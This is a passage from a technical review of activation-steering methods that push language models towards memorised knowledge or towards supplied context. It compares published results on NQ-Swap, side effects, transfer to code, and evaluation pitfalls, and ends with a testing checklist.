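Setting $\beta$ to $-1$ leaves only $\Delta_{\text{without}}$, which is the same as deleting the context. Deletion is the obvious baseline for any method that steers towards memory, but it doesn't work when another part of the request depends on the context.

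### Adding vectors, features and gates

The simplest way to change the activations is to add a multiple of a mean-difference vector, which is the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. *ContextFocus* (2026) uses steering of this general kind to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the context, with a multiplier of 2 at layer 13. One prompt states that GB News comes from the United Kingdom and that the country's currency is the Swedish krona. The unsteered model corrected the claim and answered pound sterling, while the steered model answered krona.

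*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* introduces SpARE, which ranks the features of a sparse autoencoder by mutual information. This measures how much a feature's activity reveals about whether the answer came from memory or context. SpARE then removes features that accompany the unwanted source and adds features that accompany the wanted one.

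For Llama 3 8B, SpARE steers layers 13 to 16. *REAL* (2025) trained its own classifier on each of the model's 32 layers, at about three minutes per layer, and added layers 5, 11 and 12 to these. The larger set gave better results, which may be because the layers were better chosen or only because more layers were steered.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that some single features worked better than SpARE's whole set, which can exceed 50 features in one layer. Their method looks for the features through which others act:

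1. In each of a range of layers, take the ten features most closely associated with context answers.
2. Strengthen each feature separately on ten prompts. In its own layer and each later one, record the five features whose activity rises most.
3. Rank the features by how many others raise them.
4. Steer the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 prompts to find the layer with the most effective one, then steer the top-ranked features in that layer and earlier ones together.

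This leaves 8 to 15 features. The researchers tested them on prompts where the model had ignored a passage and answered from memory, so the unsteered models gave the context answer at most 3% of the time. On NQ-Swap, the method raised this to 72.8% in Llama-3-8B (against 68.8% for SpARE), 50.7% in Llama-3.1-8B (against 48.8%) and 79.3% in Gemma-2-9B (against 69.5%). Across NQ-Swap and a second dataset, MacNoise, the average gain over SpARE was about 10 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 18%. More than half of that gain came from Gemma on MacNoise, where SpARE did poorly.

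The stronger result may be on prompts unlike those used to choose the features. With features chosen on NQ-Swap, SpARE lowered Llama-3-8B's rate of context answers on more elaborate counterfactual passages from 51.7% to 22.4%. The smaller feature set raised the rate to 58.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that strengthening a key feature in layer 28 of Gemma made most heads in a later layer attend more to the context answer. This is consistent with stronger copying, and they steered only towards context, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same features could restore an answer from memory.

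Other methods train a small controller to set the strength for each prompt. *SHIFT* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate module that adjusts the model's internal representations during generation. The original weights stay frozen, and the trainable parameters are less than 0.01% of the total. *SPARK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to set how much each layer's MLP contributes. Its learned policy depends on the conflicts and rewards used in training, and its most extensive comparisons are on question answering, so it may not suit documents with partial or mixed evidence.

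| Method | What it changes | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Scores of the next token | Full output scores | A second run for every token |
| Mean-difference vector | The activation at one layer | Activations | Example prompts for the averages, and almost nothing in use |
| SpARE and key path identification | Selected features in several layers | Activations and a trained sparse autoencoder | Choosing the features, and training an autoencoder if none exists |
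| SHIFT and SPARK | Internal contributions, through learned controls | Activations and the means to train | Training on constructed conflicts |

Mapping the links between features in Gemma-2-9B took 3.89 hours on one A100 processor. Zhang and colleagues found no satisfactory autoencoders for models of 70 billion parameters or more, and consider training new ones too expensive.

### One vector in four models

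The most direct comparison of these methods is in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, where Lou, Hu and colleagues tested a mean-difference vector in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned. For each question they ran a clean prompt, containing only the question, and a conflict prompt that put a false passage before it. They built the vector from questions that the model answered correctly in several wordings but got wrong after the passage. At the last token of the prompt,

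$$v = \bar h_{\text{clean}} - \bar h_{\text{conflict}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should move the answer towards memory and a negative one towards context. The steering layer was the one where the two averages had the lowest cosine similarity, excluding the final layer because it may already encode the answer. This rule selected layer 10 in Llama, 21 in Qwen, and 16 in both Gemma and Mistral. It doesn't require comparing steering results across layers, but when every layer was tested, the selected ones were among the most effective.

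The definition gives the strength a natural unit, since $\alpha = 1$ moves the average conflict activation onto the clean average. Larger values move it past the clean average. Negative values move it further from the clean average than it was without steering, so steering towards context always takes it outside the range between the two averages.

The researchers used validation questions from NQ-Swap to choose a separate strength for each of the two directions, then measured the share of answers that named only the desired candidate. The last two columns below are simple averages over the four models.

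| Method on NQ-Swap | Llama, towards memory | Llama, towards context | Four models, towards memory | Four models, towards context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 33.7% | 49.4% | 39% | 46% |
| ContextFocus | 44.6% | 56.8% | 47% | 52% |
| Minder and colleagues' direction | 53.5% | 52.3% | 54% | 53% |
| PH3 | 48.3% | 52.4% | 52% | 52% |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5% | 53.4% | 60% | 58% |
| JuICE | 53.4% | 54.5% | 61% | 57% |
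| SpARE | 58.7% | 52.7% | 60% | 58% |
| Mean-difference vector | 56.8% | 55.5% | 63% | 59% |

The simple vector does at least as well on average as methods that choose heads or features, and it is much easier to build. Its lead is too small to settle a ranking. The test set contains at most 15% of NQ-Swap, or about 600 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 4 points or more. One group ran all the methods and presumably knew best how to tune its own. ContextFocus was also at a disadvantage in the memory columns because it is designed to make models follow the context.

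The published table has errors too. It swaps the citations for JuICE and PH3, and it cites the SpARE paper for CK-PLUG. These are probably just citation mistakes, but they leave some doubt about which implementation produced which row. The table also marks 55.5% as the best result for steering Llama towards context, although ContextFocus scored 56.8% and another baseline scored 57.2%.

Llama's rates of 56.8% and 55.5% were measured separately, and the paper doesn't report pair accuracy, the share of questions on which both settings worked. That share could be anywhere from 12.3% ($56.8 + 55.5 - 100$) to 55.5%. Deleting the passage would also score higher than every method in the memory columns, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answers correctly without a passage.

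The control vector, computed from a random split of the prompts, changed almost nothing. The average difference between two random groups is close to zero, so this control is informative only if its vector has the same length as the real one.

Where exactly the intervention is made can matter more than which method is used. Adding the vector after layer 16's MLP raised the share of Gemma's answers that came from memory to 80.9%. Adding a vector calculated between that layer's attention and MLP left the share at 33.8%, almost the unsteered rate. In Mistral, though, the earlier position worked better for steering towards context, at 71.1% against 60.2%.

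### A vector for the source, or for the presence of a passage

A conflict prompt contains a passage and a clean prompt doesn't, so the vector may encode little more than the presence of text to read. Lou and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the conflicting passages with ones that agreed with the model's memory, or with passages taken from another question.

| Dataset and desired answer | Unsteered | Vector from conflicting text | Vector from agreeing text | Vector from irrelevant text |
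|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, memory | 15.9% | 86.5% | 72.6% | 74.0% |
| MacNoise, memory | 46.2% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 62.1% |
| MemoTrap, memory | 67.1% | 84.1% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| CounterFact, memory | 36.0% | 54.4% | 46.1% | 49.1% |
| ParaConflict, context | 81.7% | 96.5% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| MacNoise, context | 27.4% | 44.5% | 31.2% | 34.0% |
| MemoTrap, context | 29.7% | 57.0% | 49.9% | 47.5% |
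| CounterFact, context | 60.8% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 55.1% |

MemoTrap asks for an unusual ending to a familiar phrase, so its context answer comes from an instruction instead of a false statement.

On ParaConflict, the vector built from agreeing text raised memory answers by 56.7 percentage points, compared with 70.6 for the vector built from conflicting text. About 80% of the gain can therefore be obtained without conflict in the prompts used to build the vector. Irrelevant text worked slightly better than agreeing text. The vector from agreeing text achieved 77% of the conflicting-text vector's gain on MacNoise, 55% on CounterFact and 27% on MemoTrap.

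Lou and colleagues conclude that the vector captures more than sensitivity to context, because the vector from conflicting text always worked best. This is a fair conclusion, and the evidence for it is stronger when steering towards context, where the vector from agreeing text produced only 18% of the gain on ParaConflict and made results worse on CounterFact. But the vector could still mostly capture sensitivity to context, at least when steering towards memory on ParaConflict. The vectors from conflicting and agreeing text also had a cosine similarity of 0.90, so about 81% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

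A researcher would get a cleaner vector by using only conflict prompts, taking the average for those the model answers from memory and subtracting the average for those it answers from context. Every prompt would then contain a false passage. The researcher would still have to match the two groups on prompt format and on how familiar the subjects are, as for a probe.

### What steering does to other answers

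A method that makes a model follow documents well may still be a poor choice if it makes the model's ordinary answers worse. Lou and colleagues applied their fixed settings to questions without a passage, all of which the unsteered model had answered correctly.

| Dataset | Steered towards memory | Steered towards context |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 98.0% | 85.5% |
| MacNoise | 80.8% | 86.7% |
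| MemoTrap | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| CounterFact | 88.8% | 91.7% |

Some loss from steering towards context is understandable, because nothing in the prompt can replace the weakened memory. It is more surprising that steering towards memory, the source the model needed, lost nearly a fifth of the correct answers on MacNoise. An ideal switch should leave these answers unchanged or make them more secure.

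A likely reason is that the activation for a prompt without a passage is already near the clean average. Adding the vector moves it well past that average, to values that may not occur in ordinary use. The settings might work better if an operator applied them only to prompts with a detected conflict, as Zhou and colleagues do with decoding.

Steering can also make some outputs unusable. An appendix gives the number of valid outputs at each steering strength and the percentage with the desired answer. If the percentages cover only valid outputs, multiplying the two gives the approximate number of desired answers.

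| Dataset and desired answer | Rate, unsteered → steered | Valid outputs, unsteered → steered | Desired answers, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, memory | 15.9% → 85.6% | 1,711 → 1,687 | 272 → 1,444 |
| MacNoise, memory | 46.7% → 72.4% | 1,047 → 749 | 489 → 542 |
| MemoTrap, memory | 67.0% → 85.6% | 624 → 465 | 418 → 398 |
| CounterFact, memory | 36.1% → 48.1% | 2,160 → 1,565 | 780 → 753 |
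| ParaConflict, context | 81.8% → 98.8% | 1,711 → 1,292 | 1,400 → 1,276 |
| MacNoise, context | 27.3% → 43.8% | 1,047 → 706 | 286 → 309 |
| MemoTrap, context | 30.1% → 58.0% | 624 → 571 | 188 → 331 |
| CounterFact, context | 60.8% → 63.0% | 2,160 → 2,005 | 1,313 → 1,263 |

On this reading, every rate rose, but the number of desired answers fell in four of the eight cases. On MacNoise, the rate of memory answers rose to 72.4%, but their share of all prompts rose only from 46.7% to 51.8%. Steering towards memory still had a large effect on ParaConflict, because few outputs became invalid. The main results may not have this problem, since Lou and colleagues state that they keep outputs naming both answers or neither in the total.

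Individual outputs show failures that rates can hide. One model's context placed George V Coast in Africa. When asked for the continent, the model answered "Africa" at every positive steering strength up to 3 and never gave "Antarctica". Other outputs combined the memorised answer with the one from the context. For example, one said the Titanic sank at Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean. Stronger steering sometimes led to repetition or unrelated explanations.

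Zhang and colleagues found that side effects also depend on where in the text the steering applies. On prompts without a conflict, their small feature set kept accuracy between 95.0% and 99.2%, while SpARE's ranged from 76.8% to 95.3%. Neither method changed MMLU scores much when applied at the last prompt token. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its working, SpARE lowered Gemma's accuracy from 62.6% to 55.4% with features chosen on NQ-Swap, and the small set lowered it to 61.6%.

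When the researchers steered every token, SpARE's MMLU scores fell to between 23% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the models began to produce fragments of web addresses. The small set still scored between 60.1% and 67.1%. A setting that looks harmless at one token can therefore severely degrade a model's performance when applied at every token.

### Transfer to other facts and tasks

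A vector that works only on the dataset used to build it has little practical value. Lou and colleagues built one from NQ-Swap and applied it to other datasets without rebuilding it. All the changes were in the intended direction, but their size depended heavily on the model and dataset. In Llama, memory answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict and from 46.2% to 60.0% on MacNoise, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. In Gemma, memory answers on CounterFact rose from 48.0% to 76.8%.

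The steering strengths may not have transferred across datasets as well as the vector did. Lou and colleagues write that they chose the strengths only on NQ-Swap, but the appendix lists different selected values for each dataset, from 1.6 on ParaConflict to 3.0 on CounterFact when steering towards memory. An operator who has to choose a new strength for each kind of document needs labelled examples of each kind.

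They also tried the vector on tasks that require information from the prompt. RGB supplies false passages, CRAG supplies web extracts, and LoCoMo and LongMemEval contain questions about long conversations. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Task | Llama, unsteered → steered | Gemma, unsteered → steered |
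|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 26.6 → 27.7 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 8.8 → 10.5 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.0 → 44.2 |
| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 29.2 → 30.5 |

Only RGB shows a large gain, and it is hardly a new kind of task, because each of its 100 questions comes with a false passage that contradicts a familiar fact. The gain on IFEval is about seven prompts out of 500. Most of the other tasks contain no memorised answer that competes with the text, so a small improvement on them could come from using the prompt more, whatever the model remembers. Lou and colleagues describe the direction as a general preference for external knowledge, which fits the results better than a switch specific to conflicts between memory and context.

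The sign convention for these tasks is also unclear. Positive steering strengths should favour memory, but the appendix lists positive strengths for answers that moved towards the supplied text. In one such case, from RGB, the model's answer for the winner of the 2020 US presidential election changed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The researchers probably reversed the sign for these tasks, but anyone reusing the vector should check the sign first.

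These results can be reconciled with those of Shih and colleagues, who found that a direction learned on colours had little effect on materials, because the two experiments test different things. Pushing the model along a direction with tuned strength can change its answers on a new dataset even if the unedited model hardly relies on that direction. Only exchanging natural values along the direction tests whether the model relies on it.

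The directions also come from different comparisons. Lou and colleagues compared prompts with and without a passage, while Shih and colleagues compared prompts that both contained a claim and differed only in its authority. To compare the two findings fairly, a researcher could take two NQ-Swap prompts, one answered from memory and one from context, and swap only their activations' values along Lou and colleagues' vector. Repeating this on CounterFact with the same vector would show whether the vector's role in the model's unsteered choices transfers, as well as its power to steer.

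### Code, larger models and models that reason

Documentation often contradicts what a model has memorised about a programming language, so code is a realistic test. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They had each model write a Python function, then told it that one of the built-in functions or operators it had used no longer existed or had a new name. The models kept using the old version most of the time.

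They built a steering vector from the average difference between conflict prompts and ordinary prompts, keeping only the part along a probe's direction. They then added or subtracted the vector without rescaling it. In the 8B model, on one set of programming problems, steering toward memory switched 26.1% of the answers that hadn't already come from memory, and steering toward context switched 10.5% of those that hadn't already come from context. When they built the vector from questions about capitals and Olympic winners and used it on code, the rates were 25.0% and 9.2%, or 12.6% overall.

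The abstract presents 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table gives it as the success rate itself and contains no such baseline. The missing baseline matters for code because a model can solve a problem in several ways. When a function has been removed, any program that doesn't use it counts as following the context, so a random disturbance that changes the program could count as a success. Bae and colleagues ran test suites on the unsteered programs, but the steering rates depend only on which functions appear in the steered programs.

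Some rates are also based on very few prompts. For capitals, the 8B model answered from memory so often that few prompts were left to steer towards memory, so its 20% success rate in that direction probably represents one answer out of about five. The weak effects may still help show how large a steering vector needs to be, since Bae and colleagues used one no larger than the average natural difference, while Lou and colleagues often needed a larger one.

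Evidence beyond small, conventional models is limited. Lou and colleagues tested four larger instruction-tuned models on NQ-Swap and MacNoise, and in most cases answers again moved towards memory as $\alpha$ increased. They ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, so their main results provide little evidence about models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Such a model might compare the two answers long after the token where the vector acted.

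Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts, which gives an operator another place to intervene. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues identified experts that specialise in using the context and increase attention to its relevant parts, and used this to choose which experts to fine-tune. Their experiment doesn't address whether a single vector would work as well when different tokens pass through different experts.

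### A checklist for testing a steering method

1. Steer the same conflict prompts in both directions and report pair accuracy. Also give the shares of memory, context, both and neither, with unusable outputs included in the total.
2. Fix the vector, layer, token positions and strength before looking at the test results. Then try facts, formats and tasks that played no part in choosing them, including some where the model has to reason from the context instead of copying a word.
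3. Compare the vector with others of equal length built from agreeing and irrelevant text. Compare the whole method with a plain instruction and, when steering towards memory, with deleting the context.
4. Apply both settings to questions without a passage and to passages that agree with memory. Count correct answers that become wrong, even if the average score hardly changes.
5. Read a sample of full outputs for repetition, mixed answers and irrelevant text. Measure arithmetic and general knowledge at the strength intended for use, with the steering applied to the same tokens as in the finished system.
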